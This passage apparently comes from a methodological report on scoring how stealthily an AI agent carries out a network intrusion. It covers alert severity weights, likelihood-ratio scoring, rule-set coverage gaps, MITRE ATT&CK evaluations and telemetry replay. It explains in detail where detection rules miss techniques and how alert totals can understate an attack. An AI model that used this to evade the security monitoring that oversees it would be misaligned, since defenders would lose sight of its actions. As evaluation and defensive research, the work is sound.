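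A configuration fault can also give an alert the wrong priority. In one bug report to OISF, the foundation that develops Suricata, a user's installation didn't recognise the class "command-and-control", which covers traffic between malware and its operator. Suricata gave a rule in that class the default priority of 3, the same as harmless traffic. It warns about each unknown class only once, so evaluators should check the start-up messages before the first run.

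A Suricata alert can contain two contradictory severity grades. The forum post *In the suricata.rules file i can see signature_severity* quotes a rule that detects traffic from a file-sharing network. The rule's own tags graded it "Informational" with "High" confidence, but Suricata recorded its severity as 1, the highest, because it derives that number from the rule's class, in this case a violation of company policy. Evaluators therefore have to report which field they used.

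All these grades depend on human judgement. In *How do elastic Apply Severity to pre-built rules?*, a thread on Elastic's forum, Oliver2 asked whether the severities of Elastic's ready-made rules were based on a documented framework. Someone signing as "Garrett" replied that he could find no document that maps attack techniques to severities, and described the grades as a combination of the rule author's interpretation, categorisation and expertise. Evaluators who use several tools also use their own judgement when they convert each product's grades to a common scale.

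### How the distances change the ranking

Severity labels rank critical above high, but they don't specify whether critical is twice as bad or fifty times as bad. Vendors have to choose the spacing between labels when they turn them into numbers. TeskaLabs, which sells log management software, gives Sigma's five labels the values 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Splunk uses 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for similar labels, and notes that its range is not an industry standard.

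In a hypothetical example, agent A raises 40 low alerts, while agent B raises two high alerts and one critical alert. The table gives their weighted scores under five sets of weights. The Elastic row uses the highest values in the low, medium and high bands, and 99 for a critical alert. Any other value in the critical band would leave the agents' order unchanged.

| Weights for low, medium, high and critical | Agent A | Agent B | Stealthier by score |
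|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (a plain count) | 40 | 3 | B |
| 21, 47, 73, 99 (Elastic) | 840 | 245 | B |
| 30, 50, 70, 90 (TeskaLabs) | 1,200 | 230 | B |
| 40, 60, 80, 100 (Splunk) | 1,600 | 260 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 40 | 1,200 | A |

B looks more than three times stealthier with Elastic's scores, but A looks thirty times stealthier if each severity level scores ten times the one below it. B looks stealthier on all three vendors' scales mainly because their scores are fairly evenly spaced and stop at 100. A critical alert is worth 2.5 low alerts on Splunk's scale, three on TeskaLabs' and 4.7 on Elastic's. This spacing is harmless when an analyst sorts a queue of alerts by score, because sorting uses only the order. But a sum also depends on the distances between scores, so the agreement between these vendors is weak evidence that B was stealthier.

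If each severity level counts *k* times as much as the level below it, A scores 40 and B scores 2*k*² + *k*³. The two scores are equal when *k* is about 2.87, and above that A ranks as stealthier. Doubling the weight at each level and roughly tripling it are both defensible, but doubling favors B and tripling favors A.

Some security teams in effect give low alerts a weight of zero. Nextron Systems' *Sigma*, part of the manual for a product that runs Sigma rules, recommends enabling critical rules first, then high ones, and generally leaving low and informational rules disabled. A team that followed this advice would receive no alerts from agent A. But under both Sigma's and Elastic's definitions, low alerts can matter in combination, and 40 of them from one attack may be such a combination.

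### A comparison that needs no weights

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. To find them, evaluators count each agent's alerts at or above every severity level:

| | Low or above | Medium or above | High or above | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If one agent has as many alerts as the other or fewer in every column, its score will be no higher under any non-negative weights that rise with severity. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A has more alerts in the first column and B has more in the other three.

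The proof splits each weight into steps. A high alert gets the weight of a low alert, plus the extra weight for moving from low to medium, plus the extra weight for moving from medium to high. Number the levels from 1, the lowest, to *K*, the highest. Let *n(j)* be the number of alerts at level *j*, *w(j)* the weight of each, and *C(j)* the number of alerts at level *j* or above. Every alert at level *j* or above includes step *j* exactly once, so

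S = Σ *w(j)* *n(j)* = Σ [*w(j)* − *w(j − 1)*] *C(j)*, with *w(0)* = 0.

The weights are non-negative and never fall as severity rises, so every difference in the square brackets is zero or more. If the first agent's *C(j)* is no larger than the second agent's at every level, each term in the first agent's sum is also no larger, so its total is no larger either.

The converse also holds. If the first agent has more alerts than the second at or above some level, it will score higher when an evaluator gives a weight of 1 to alerts at or above that level and 0 to the rest. (If the weights have to rise at every level, adding a very small amount at each step doesn't change the result.) So when each agent has the higher count in some column, as A and B do, an evaluator can always choose weights that give either one the higher score.

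The two runs from the report's first worked example also fail the test. The password-guessing run has 5 alerts at low severity or above, 4 at medium or above and 1 at high or above, while the run with three high alerts has 3 at each level. This is why changing the weight of a high alert from 10 to 4 reversed their order.

The test can settle comparisons that look mixed at first. In another constructed example, agent D raises ten low and two medium alerts, and agent E raises eight low, four medium and one high. D has more low alerts than E, but its cumulative counts are 12, 2, 0 and 0, against 13, 5, 1 and 0 for E, so D scores no higher than E under any sensible weights. With Elastic's scores, for example, D has 304 and E has 429.

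Evaluators can also run the test on excess alert counts, even negative ones, because the proof doesn't require the counts to be positive. With several monitoring tools, they can compare the agents within each tool. If one agent has no more alerts than another at every level of every tool, its total is no higher, no matter how the evaluators convert between the tools' scales. This stricter test settles fewer comparisons, but evaluators don't have to decide whether Wazuh's level 10 corresponds to Elastic's medium or high.

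### Multiplying impact by confidence

Splunk combines severity and fidelity in one number. Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* gives the formula for the detection rules in its library:

risk score = impact × confidence / 100.

In risk-based alerting (RBA), a rule's risk score is its impact multiplied by its confidence, divided by 100. Impact is the effect the attack would have on the organisation, and confidence is how accurately the rule detects the attack. The rule's author chooses both numbers, from 0 to 100, by judgement. A rule with an impact of 80 and a confidence of 50 gets a risk score of 40, the same as a rule with an impact of 50 and a confidence of 80.

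If confidence were the true percentage of the rule's alerts that came from attacks, multiplying it by the impact would give the average harm behind an alert. But as Axelsson's example shows, that percentage depends on how common attacks are, and someone writing a rule for thousands of customers can't know that for each of them.

Even with accurate numbers, the product doesn't measure stealth. Take the decoy server from the first section, which hardly anyone but an intruder would contact, and the data-theft rule that a new backup job can set off. A rule's author might give the decoy rule an impact of 20 and a confidence of 95, for a score of 19, and the theft rule an impact of 90 and a confidence of 30, for a score of 27. The theft alert scores higher, although the decoy alert is much better evidence that someone has broken in. That ranking may suit a company deciding what to protect first,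 but it probably doesn't suit an evaluator measuring how clearly an agent revealed itself.

Splunk adds up these scores for each user or machine instead of sending every alert to an analyst. One of its standard rules raises an alert when the total passes 100 within 24 hours, so three detections scoring 40 each would be enough. The total has no upper limit, and repeated alerts from one rule can keep raising it unless something removes the duplicates.

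Administrators can also adjust the scores according to who or what is affected. Splunk gives the example of doubling the score for a director's laptop. In a stealth test, this would make an agent look noisier just because it landed on that laptop. The adjustment makes sense if the security team responds faster to alerts from that machine. Otherwise, evaluators should switch it off, or at least use the same target machines for every agent.

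Before multiplying a severity weight by a fidelity weight, evaluators should check whether the severity grade already includes fidelity, because if it does, the product counts fidelity twice. Sigma's critical level requires near-certainty, and Wazuh's level 15 excludes false positives. Sublime Security's *Rule Severity* explicitly defines severity as "confidence-weighted impact".

Fidelity can also vary between alerts from one rule. One of Elastic's *prebuilt rules* for Amazon's cloud service looks for signs that someone is misusing another person's credentials. It assigns high fidelity when activity comes from several addresses, networks, cities and programs, and medium or low fidelity to less suspicious combinations. A single weight for the whole rule would lose this distinction. These grades are only what the rule writer expects, but evaluators who have quiet runs can measure fidelity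 themselves.

### Fidelity weights from measured rates

Let *p* be the chance that a rule fires at least once in an attack run, and *q* the chance that it fires at least once in a quiet run of the same length. The ratio *p*/*q* measures how strongly the rule's firing points to an attack. The odds of an attack are the chance that one is under way divided by the chance that none is. For a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack, Bayes' theorem gives

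odds after the rule fires = odds before × *p*/*q*.

If rules fire independently of each other in both attack runs and quiet runs, the defender multiplies the odds of an attack by *p*/*q* for each rule that fires. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the natural weight for a rule that fires is ln(*p*/*q*).

A rule that doesn't fire is evidence too. The chance of silence is 1 − *p* in an attack run and 1 − *q* in a quiet run, so a silent rule contributes ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]. The full score is

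L = Σ ln(*p*/*q*) over the rules that fired + Σ ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] over the rules that stayed silent.

In a constructed example, rule X fires in 60 per cent of attack runs and 1 per cent of quiet runs, so an alert from it has a weight of ln 60, or 4.09. Rule Y fires in 80 per cent of attack runs but also in 50 per cent of quiet runs, so its alert has a weight of ln 1.6, or 0.47. Rule Y detects more of the attacks, but its alert has only about a ninth of the weight of rule X's. When the rules don't fire, their weights are nearly the same, at −0.91 for X and −0.92 for Y.

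| Rule X | Rule Y | L | Effect on the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 4.56 | Multiplied by 96 |
| Fires | Silent | 3.18 | Multiplied by 24 |
| Silent | Fires | −0.44 | Multiplied by 0.65 |
| Silent | Silent | −1.82 | Multiplied by 0.16 |

In the third row, only Y raises an alert. The silence of the more reliable rule outweighs that alert, so an attack is slightly less likely than before. Without the term for silent rules, the score would be +0.47, and the alert would count as evidence of an attack.

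An evaluator already knows that an attack took place, so L measures how much evidence of one the alerts would give a defender who knew every rule's *p* and *q*. Even a high L may leave that defender unsure. If the odds of an attack in any five-hour period are 1 to 1,000, alerts from both rules raise them to 96 to 1,000, a chance of about 9 per cent.

The values of *p* depend on which attacks the evaluators use to estimate them. If every reference attack relies on network scanning, rules for scanning will get high weights, and an agent that breaks in without scanning will score low partly because it was unlike the reference attacks. The reference attacks should therefore be varied, and they should exclude the run being scored, because otherwise the agent's own alerts would help set the weights used to judge it.

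Small samples cause a more immediate problem. If a rule never fires in the quiet runs, the measured *q* is zero and the weight is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of runs in which the rule fired and 1 to the total number of runs. With ten attack runs and ten quiet runs, a rule that fires in six attacks and no quiet run then has *p* = 6.5/11 and *q* = 0.5/11, for a weight of ln 13, or 2.56. Even a rule that fires in every attack and no quiet run gets a weight of only ln 21, or 3.04. Ten quiet runs are too few to justify the weight of 4.09 for rule X, because they can't distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent. More quiet data would help only if it included the ordinary activity that sets off the rule at a real company.

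The formula also ignores how often a rule fires within a run. A rule that fires in every run, with or without an attack, has *p* = *q* = 1 and a weight of zero, even if attacks triple its alerts. Evaluators can use counts for such rules. If the alerts follow a Poisson distribution with an average of *b* in quiet runs and *a* in attack runs, then *n* alerts contribute

*n* ln(*a*/*b*) − (*a* − *b*).

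For a rule that averages two alerts in quiet runs and six in attack runs, six alerts contribute 2.59 and two alerts contribute −1.80. Zero alerts contribute −4, so the formula already accounts for a rule that doesn't fire. However, real alerts often arrive in bursts, and the formula would overstate the evidence from a burst.

### Why correlated rules break the sum

The sum in L is correct only if the rules fire independently of each other within attack runs and within quiet runs, and often they don't. If evaluators install a second copy of rule X under another name, the two copies always fire together. The second copy adds no information, so the odds should still rise by a factor of 60. But the sum includes 4.09 twice, which multiplies the odds by 3,600. A milder form of this error occurs when rules from different tools detect the same action.

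Correlation can also make the sum too small. Suppose two rules with the same rates as X always fire together in attacks but fire independently in quiet runs. Both then fire in 60 per cent of attacks and only 0.01 per cent of quiet runs, so the true ratio is 6,000, while the summed weights imply 3,600. An evaluator therefore can't correct for correlation by scaling every weight down.

Silences are especially likely to be correlated. If the server's log connection fails, every rule that depends on its logs goes silent at once. Thirty such rules with a silence term of −0.9 each would add −27 to the sum, which would count as overwhelming evidence that no attack took place. Evaluators should leave a rule out of the sum whenever its data source was not working.

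Merging duplicate alerts across tools removes some of the correlation. Evaluators can also treat a group of related rules as one rule that fires when any member does, and measure *p* and *q* for the whole group. For the two copies of X, this gives the correct weight of 4.09. Grouping loses some information when the members detect different things, but estimating how dozens of rules depend on each other would take far more runs than most projects have.

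### Weights from the chance of investigation

L describes a defender who makes full use of the alerts. Real security teams investigate only some alerts, so evaluators can instead base each alert's weight on the chance that an analyst will investigate it.

Let *r* be that chance for one alert. The chance that analysts ignore the alert is 1 − *r*. If they decide about each alert independently, the chance that they ignore every alert is the product of all the (1 − *r*) terms. Defining the weight as

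*w* = −ln(1 − *r*)

turns the product into a sum S, and the chance that analysts investigate at least one alert is

1 − exp(−S).

In the earlier example of agents A and B, if we assume *r* is 0.002 for a low alert, 0.3 for a high alert and 0.8 for a critical alert, the weights are 0.002, 0.357 and 1.609.

Agent A's 40 low alerts give S = 0.080, so the chance that analysts investigate at least one is 7.7 per cent. For B, S is 2 × 0.357 + 1.609 = 2.32, and the chance is 90 per cent. A is much stealthier by this measure, and would need about 1,160 low alerts to match B's score.

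The weights for low, high and critical alerts are in the ratio 1 to 178 to 804, close to the seemingly extreme weights of 1, 100 and 1,000. But these ratios depend on the assumed values of *r*. If analysts investigated 2 per cent of low alerts instead of 0.2 per cent, A's chance of attracting an investigation would be 55 per cent. If they investigated more than about 5.6 per cent, A would be more likely than B to attract one.

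The main advantage of investigation-based weights is that a SOC can check them against its own records. It can look up whether its analysts open more than 5.6 per cent of low alerts, but it has no way to check whether a critical alert is worth 1,000 low ones. Until evaluators have such records, which a later section discusses, they should report the value of *r* at which the ranking changes.

The independence assumption matters little in this example. However the analysts' decisions depend on each other, the chance of at least one investigation lies between the largest *r* in the run and the sum of all the *r* values. That range is 0.2 to 8 per cent for A and 80 to 100 per cent for B. A's chance would be 0.2 per cent if an analyst made one decision about all 40 identical alerts. The ranges don't overlap, so A is still stealthier as long as the values of *r* are right.

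But *r* can change with the number of alerts. A team with thousands of alerts may investigate a smaller share of them. A tool that adds up scores has the opposite effect. If each of A's low alerts has a score of 21 and they all concern one machine, the fifth brings the total to 105, past the threshold of 100 in Splunk's standard rule. The analyst then receives a single combined alert, and may be far more likely to investigate it than any one low alert. If A spreads the same 40 alerts evenly over ten machines, each machine has a total of 84 and the rule never fires. The right unit for *r* is therefore whatever the analyst sees, which may be an incident rather than a separate alert.

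In version 8.3 of its Enterprise Security product, Splunk introduced a score from 0 to 100 for each user or machine, which it describes as an instant "threat probability". Before calling any such score a probability, someone would have to check that, for example, about 70 per cent of the cases with a score of 70 are real threats. The result of 1 − exp(−S) needs the same kind of check, against how often analysts investigated similar sets of alerts.

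The formula should use only alerts that the evaluators have traced to the agent. An analyst may open a background alert during an attack, but that doesn't make the agent noisy. Subtracting the background instead can make S, and therefore the probability, negative.

When an agent has several runs, evaluators should calculate the probability of investigation for each run and then average the probabilities. For example, if one run has S = 0 and another has S = 4.6, the probabilities are 0 and 99 per cent, which average about 50 per cent. Averaging S first gives 2.3, which converts to 90 per cent even though one of the two runs raised no alerts.

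## Testing how far the score depends on the rules deployed

Severity weights can't make up for a missing rule, because an action that no rule covers adds nothing to the score. An alert score therefore depends on both the agent and the rule set, so a different rule set can change which of two agents looks stealthier.

### What the rule set contributes

Let *m(a)* be the number of times an agent takes action *a*, and *c(a)* the average number of alerts that the deployed rules raise each time. Leaving aside false alarms and merging, the expected alert count is

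N = Σ *m(a)* *c(a)*, summed over all actions *a*.

The alert count depends on how many times the agent takes each kind of action (*m*) and how many alerts the rules raise each time (*c*). In a hypothetical example, an agent scans a network once, tries once to read stored passwords, and logs in remotely to 20 machines. If a company has three rules that detect scanning, one that detects password theft and none that detect remote logins, the attack raises 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 alerts. If another company has one rule for each kind of action, the same attack raises 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 alerts.

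Merging duplicates can reduce the three scanning alerts to one, but it doesn't affect the score for the 20 logins at the first company, because they produced no alerts.

### What rule sets cover

Security companies usually describe their coverage using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as stealing credentials. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a procedure is the specific way a real attacker used that method. Version 11 had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

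*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compares the ATT&CK labels in four rule sets as they stood in October 2022. Three come from the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and the fourth is Sigma, whose rules are contributed by volunteers.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
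| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Buying all three commercial products would still leave gaps, because 53 techniques had no rule in any of them. Some of these techniques, such as gathering information from social media, happen where software on a company's machines can't record them. Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of the 53 had no effective detection method available, often because the suggested one would raise too many false alarms.

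Coverage is also very uneven. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the misuse of trusted system programs to run malicious code, while roughly a tenth of the techniques had only one rule in each product. One action won't set off all 142 rules, since many look for different programs. But an agent that relies on a heavily covered technique has far more chances to raise alerts than one using a technique with a single rule.

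Coverage also depends on which rules a company turns on. When Virkud and colleagues kept only rules with a high or critical risk score, Splunk's coverage fell from 52 to 25 per cent and Elastic's from 48 to 26 per cent. So a SOC that turns off lower-risk rules to save time has a very different rule set from one that runs them all, even if both bought the same product.

Two rule sets that cover the same technique may still detect different attacks, because each rule looks for a particular procedure and one technique can have many procedures. Products also label the same threat inconsistently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as specific malware or software flaws, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up network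 addresses, but Elastic labelled it as communication with an attacker's server and Splunk labelled it as data theft.

Running these two rules over the same saved events to see whether they fire together is much safer than comparing only their labels, which would lead an evaluator to think the rules did different jobs.

The three products also tend to concentrate on the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked techniques by their share of each product's rules, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). So an agent that looks stealthy under all three commercial rule sets may just have used techniques that all three cover with few rules.

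### One attack, many products

MITRE's product evaluations give the best public evidence of how much alerts vary between detection stacks. Since 2018, MITRE has re-enacted the methods of known hacking groups against security vendors' products and recorded how each product responded to each step. It publishes the results without ranking the vendors.

Shen and colleagues analysed the first four rounds, with 37 vendors, in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. The 2020 round had 174 steps. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of them but raised alerts for only 64 (another figure in the paper implies 70, which makes little difference). FireEye's recorded about 136 and raised alerts for about 123. Measured by steps with alerts, the same attack would look almost twice as stealthy on CrowdStrike's product as on FireEye's.

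The results also show why a technique is too broad a unit. Every product recorded the technique "Archive Collected Data" in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in the 2022 round. Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can carry out the same technique in completely different ways that require different detection capabilities.

Alert totals were hard to compare in the early rounds of MITRE's evaluations. According to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, one step could produce several recorded detections in the round published in 2021, so a product could have more detections than there were steps. In the 2022 round, MITRE kept only the most informative detection for each step. That suits a measure of coverage, but it leaves out the repeated detections that an alert count would include.

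The 2024 round was more useful for measuring stealth. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that MITRE added harmless background activity, tracked false positives, and began publishing alert counts by scenario and severity. Nineteen vendors took part. The attacks imitated LockBit and Cl0p ransomware and North Korean malware for Macs.

In a later analysis, Forrester reports that a few vendors needed fewer than ten alerts per attack, while one raised over a million alerts across the three scenarios. Counting only high and critical alerts still left a wide gap, from under 10 to over 5,000.

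Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts if LockBit hit 10,000 machines, assuming 1 KB per alert and $0.30 per gigabyte. The estimates range from $0.006 to $471.192 depending on the product, which works out to between two and 157,064 alerts per machine for the same attack.

A product that raises many alerts may also raise them on harmless activity. William Booth, who ran the MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, told CyberScoop that certain vendors had 100 per cent detection but also a 90 per cent false-positive rate (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*). Such a product would be nearly useless for comparing agents, because it would flag almost anything an agent did, including routine administration.

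In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda, and only 11 vendors took part. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET each raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester attributes the low counts mainly to products merging related alerts into cases, so a low count doesn't show that a product missed more of the attack. MITRE had also changed the test to favour high-fidelity alerts, which may have encouraged vendors to reduce their totals.

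One of the 2025 tests consisted entirely of harmless activity. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason was among the products with the fewest alerts during the attacks and Sophos among those with the most, so a low alert total does not guarantee accuracy. MITRE dropped another test because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

The range also included machines without the vendors' software, which Forrester describes as a blind spot for many products.

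These evaluations probably overstate what an ordinary customer would detect. IT-Administrator calls them open-book tests, because MITRE names the imitated group months in advance and vendors configure their products for it. Vendors can also change settings during the evaluation, and MITRE marks any detection that appears only after such a change. IT-Administrator points out that such a detection shows the vendor can configure the product to catch an attack it already knows about.

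Other public tests have some of the same features. AV-Comparatives (2026) ran a 14-stage attack against products in detection-only mode and separately tested them on benign administrative work. It names only the nine products that earned certification, so its list is a selected sample of the market. These sources may also change. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined SE Labs' PIVOT programme while MITRE's evaluations face changes.

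MITRE's results show that products differ hugely in how many alerts they raise, but the products could still all rank two attackers in the same order of stealth. The 2024 data would allow a partial check, with LockBit and Cl0p standing in for two agents. If some products raised more alerts for LockBit and others raised more for Cl0p, the ranking would depend on the product.

### Five rules and ten rule sets

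The ranking of two agents can reverse even when only a few rules are involved. In a constructed example, agent A triggers rules 1 and 2 once each, and agent B triggers rules 3, 4 and 5 once each. With all five rules deployed, A has two alerts and B has three, so A appears stealthier.

Suppose a company deploys only three of the five rules. There are ten possible sets:

| Rules 1 and 2 in the set | Number of sets | A's alerts | B's alerts | Quieter agent |
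|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 3 | A |
| One of them | 6 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |

A is quieter in seven sets and B in three, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

The seven-in-ten figure depends on how many rules are in each set. With four rules, A is quieter in two of the five possible sets and ties with B in the other three. With two rules, A is quieter in three of the ten possible sets, B is quieter in one, and the other six are ties. Evaluators should base the number of rules on real deployments.

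It also treats all ten sets as equally likely, but in practice some are more common than others. If almost every company deploys rules 1 and 2, and companies differ only in their third rule, the realistic sets are the three in the last row. B would then be quieter at nearly every company.

If agent A triggers no more alerts than agent B on every rule, A's total can't be higher than B's, whichever rules are deployed. But if A triggers more alerts than B on even one rule, B will look quieter when only that rule is deployed. With hundreds of rules, most pairs of agents will probably have at least one rule that reverses their order, so the useful measure is how often realistic rule sets reverse it.

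### Replaying an attack through other rules

Replay means running different rule sets over telemetry saved from the original attack. This is faster and cheaper than testing the agent again under every rule set, and it avoids the small differences in the agent's behavior from one run to the next.

Evaluators start with telemetry from detect-only runs and quiet runs, then collect several rule sets. Splunk, Elastic and Sigma publish theirs, while Carbon Black shares its rules with customers. Restricted versions of each set, such as only the high and critical rules, are also worth including because many companies run only part of a rule set.

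The saved events usually need translation because rule sets use different names for the same information. One might use "process_name" for the name of a program and another might use "process.name". If the translation misses a field, the rules that need it won't raise alerts, and no error message will appear. Evaluators can catch this by saving the events from the harmless test actions described earlier and checking that each rule set still raises the expected alerts.

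Every rule set needs its own baseline, because a rule set that raises more alerts during an attack may also raise more when there is no attack. Evaluators should also merge and weight alerts the same way for every rule set. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a difference in scores came from the rules or the calculations.

The score also depends on when the rules were written. Suppose an evaluator records an attack in March and replays it against rules downloaded in October. If a vendor wrote some of those rules after studying the same malware or method, the attack will look noisier than it would have in March. The October rules are suitable for estimating how the attack would fare in October, but an estimate of its stealth in March should use only rules that predate the attack.

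Replay also produces a list of the agent's actions that raised no alert under any rule set. Evaluators should report how many there were and whether the telemetry needed to detect them existed. Testing more combinations of the same rules can't show how noisy those actions would be if someone wrote a rule for them.

### Removing rules and resampling families

A simple first test is to remove one rule at a time and recalculate the scores. Let *d(r)* be B's score from rule *r* minus A's score from the same rule. The total gap between the agents is

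D = Σ *d(r)*, summed over all rules *r*.

If D is positive, A looks quieter. Removing rule *r* leaves a gap of D − *d(r)*, so the order reverses only if *d(r)*, the rule's contribution to the gap, is greater than D. This shortcut works for a plain sum of scores. If evaluators merge alerts from different rules, they have to repeat the merging after each removal, because another rule may still produce an alert for the same action.

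In the five-rule case, D is 1. Removing rule 3, 4 or 5 produces a tie, and removing rule 1 or 2 widens A's lead. No single removal makes B quieter than A, so an evaluator might conclude that the ranking is fairly secure.

However, rules often come in families that detect the same kind of behaviour or depend on the same data. Suppose rules 3, 4 and 5 all detect network scanning, while rule 1 detects password guessing and rule 2 detects remote command execution. Removing the scanning family leaves A with two alerts and B with none, so A looked quieter only because there were three rules for scanning.

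Vendors apply ATT&CK labels inconsistently, so the labels are a poor way to define rule families across products. Evaluators can instead group rules that need the same data source or that regularly fire on the same events. If they can't decide between two reasonable groupings, they should try both.

Evaluators can resample rule families to see how the ranking changes across many possible rule sets. They draw families at random, returning each one to the pool before the next draw, until they have as many as they started with. A family can therefore appear more than once, as if a company had extra rules of that kind, or not at all, as if it had none.

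The constructed case has three families, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws:

| Times the scanning family appears | Number of draws | A's alerts | B's alerts | Quieter agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | A |

A is quieter in 19 of the 27 draws, or 70 per cent. For a real stack with dozens of families, a computer can make several thousand random draws instead of listing every combination.

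The 70 per cent is the share of resampled rule sets that favour A, not the probability that A is stealthier in general. It depends on how the evaluator defined the families and which rules were in the pool. Every draw also uses the same attack runs, so the figure leaves out variation between runs.

Evaluators should use resampling to supplement replaying complete rule sets. Random draws can produce combinations that no company would deploy, such as four copies of the scanning family and nothing to detect credential theft. Complete rule sets are realistic, but evaluators may have only five or six of them, and those may have similar gaps.

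### Shifts and reversals

Some rule sets simply raise more alerts for every agent, and this does no harm to a ranking. In this constructed example, four rule sets process the same two attacks:

| Rule set | Agent A | Agent B | B's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Q | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| R | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| T | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |

Both agents score ten times as high under rule set Q as under P, but agent B still scores twice as high as agent A. R also raises both scores relative to P but narrows the relative gap between them. Of these rule sets, only T reverses the order, making B appear quieter than A.

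Averaging the scores would hide this. Across all four rule sets, A averages 57.5 and B averages 81.25, so A looks quieter. Without Q, the averages are 43.3 for A and 41.7 for B, and B looks quieter. Q, the noisiest rule set, determines the result only because its scores are the largest. With products as different as those in MITRE's 2024 round, one vendor's scores could easily dominate the average.

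Evaluators can give each rule set equal influence by taking the geometric mean of the ratios. By this measure, B is 1.26 times as noisy as A across all four rule sets, and 1.08 times as noisy without Q. The method fails if either agent has a score of zero or below, which can easily happen after evaluators subtract false alarms. In that case, counting how many rule sets favour each agent works better.

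The plain count is still worth reporting because "A was quieter under three of four rule sets" is easy to understand, and a reader who uses a stack like T can see that the overall ranking doesn't apply to that stack. With more than two agents, evaluators can report this count for each pair, since the top two agents may have a stable order while two others swap places under half of the rule sets.

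When a ranking reverses, the contributions of individual rules often explain why. For example, T may be the only rule set that covers remote administration, which A uses heavily. Identifying such a rule is much more useful than reporting a percentage, because a company can check whether it has one like it.

### Where replay fails

Replay works best with rules that anyone can read and run. Many commercial EDR products also rely on automatic components whose decision logic Prinos and Brush describe as a black box. These components can change during a test, as Defender's did. An evaluator generally can't feed last month's events into such a product and get the alerts it would have raised at the time.

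The alternative is to repeat the agent's logged actions on machines that run another EDR product, much as MITRE does with its scripted attacks. This is slower than replay and works only if the commands are still valid on the new machines. The agent might have acted differently if it had received different results, so the test compares only how the products respond to one fixed sequence of actions.

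Researchers can't use MITRE's own evaluations to test how far the score depends on the rules deployed. Shen and colleagues complain that the rounds they studied came without the system logs and network events, so nobody can run a new detector over the same attacks. Those results also left out the volume of false alarms and exact response times.

Missing telemetry makes replayed attacks look stealthier than they were. In the 2020 round, only about 40 per cent of the products could record certain encrypted or application-level network traffic. If an evaluator saves events from a product without that data, rules that need it will not raise alerts. Prinos and Brush also found that some events appeared in the machines' own Windows logs but did not reliably reach Defender's search tool.

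Before comparing rule sets, evaluators should mark each rule as testable or untestable with the saved data. Suppose one set has 500 testable rules out of 520 and another has 200 out of 600. A low score from the second set is weak evidence of how the intrusion would score at a company that runs all 600. The evaluators should leave the second set out or describe it as a partial test.

Detectors that learn normal behaviour need history as well as current events. If a model normally trains on 30 days of activity, replaying only a five-hour attack will either leave it without a baseline or train it to treat the attack as normal. Rules that check addresses against lists of malicious ones have a similar problem, because the lists change. Evaluators can save the lists with the telemetry, but long periods of normal activity are harder to supply.

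Replaying saved telemetry creates a different kind of error when a company's software would have blocked the agent. A rule might have raised an alert 20 minutes into an attack, but the telemetry still includes everything the agent did afterward. If the software had stopped the agent at that point, most of the later alerts would never have occurred. The agent might also have tried something else, which the saved events don't include.

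Products that block the same attack can stop it at very different points. In MITRE's nine protection tests in the 2022 round, the share of products that blocked the attack ranged from 53 to 95 per cent. In one test that Shen and colleagues examined, most of the blocks came at the first step. In another, about half of the products intervened at the third or fourth step, and most of the others later. The results of a replay should therefore include the alerts up to several plausible stopping points as well as the total for the whole attack.

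If the original run included blocking, a replay through a detect-only rule set can't show what the agent would have done without interference.

### A fixed reference set or a sample of realistic ones

A fixed reference rule set lets different laboratories compare their results. If everyone uses the same published version, with the same logging and merging, a lower score for a new agent can't come from a change in the rules. The rules should preferably be public, so that others can rerun the test and see what it covers.

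Any gaps in the reference set affect every result. Agents that mostly use methods the set doesn't cover will look stealthy year after year, even at companies that detect those methods well. Developers might also adjust their agents to the reference set, as vendors prepare their products for MITRE's announced scenarios. A low score would then be weaker evidence of stealth on other networks.

A sample of realistic rule sets better shows how widely the result applies. It might include public and commercial rules, a version limited to serious alerts, and a set from a company with little money for monitoring. Five small variations on the Sigma rules shouldn't count as five independent sets. If evaluators know roughly how many companies use each kind of stack, they can weight the results accordingly.

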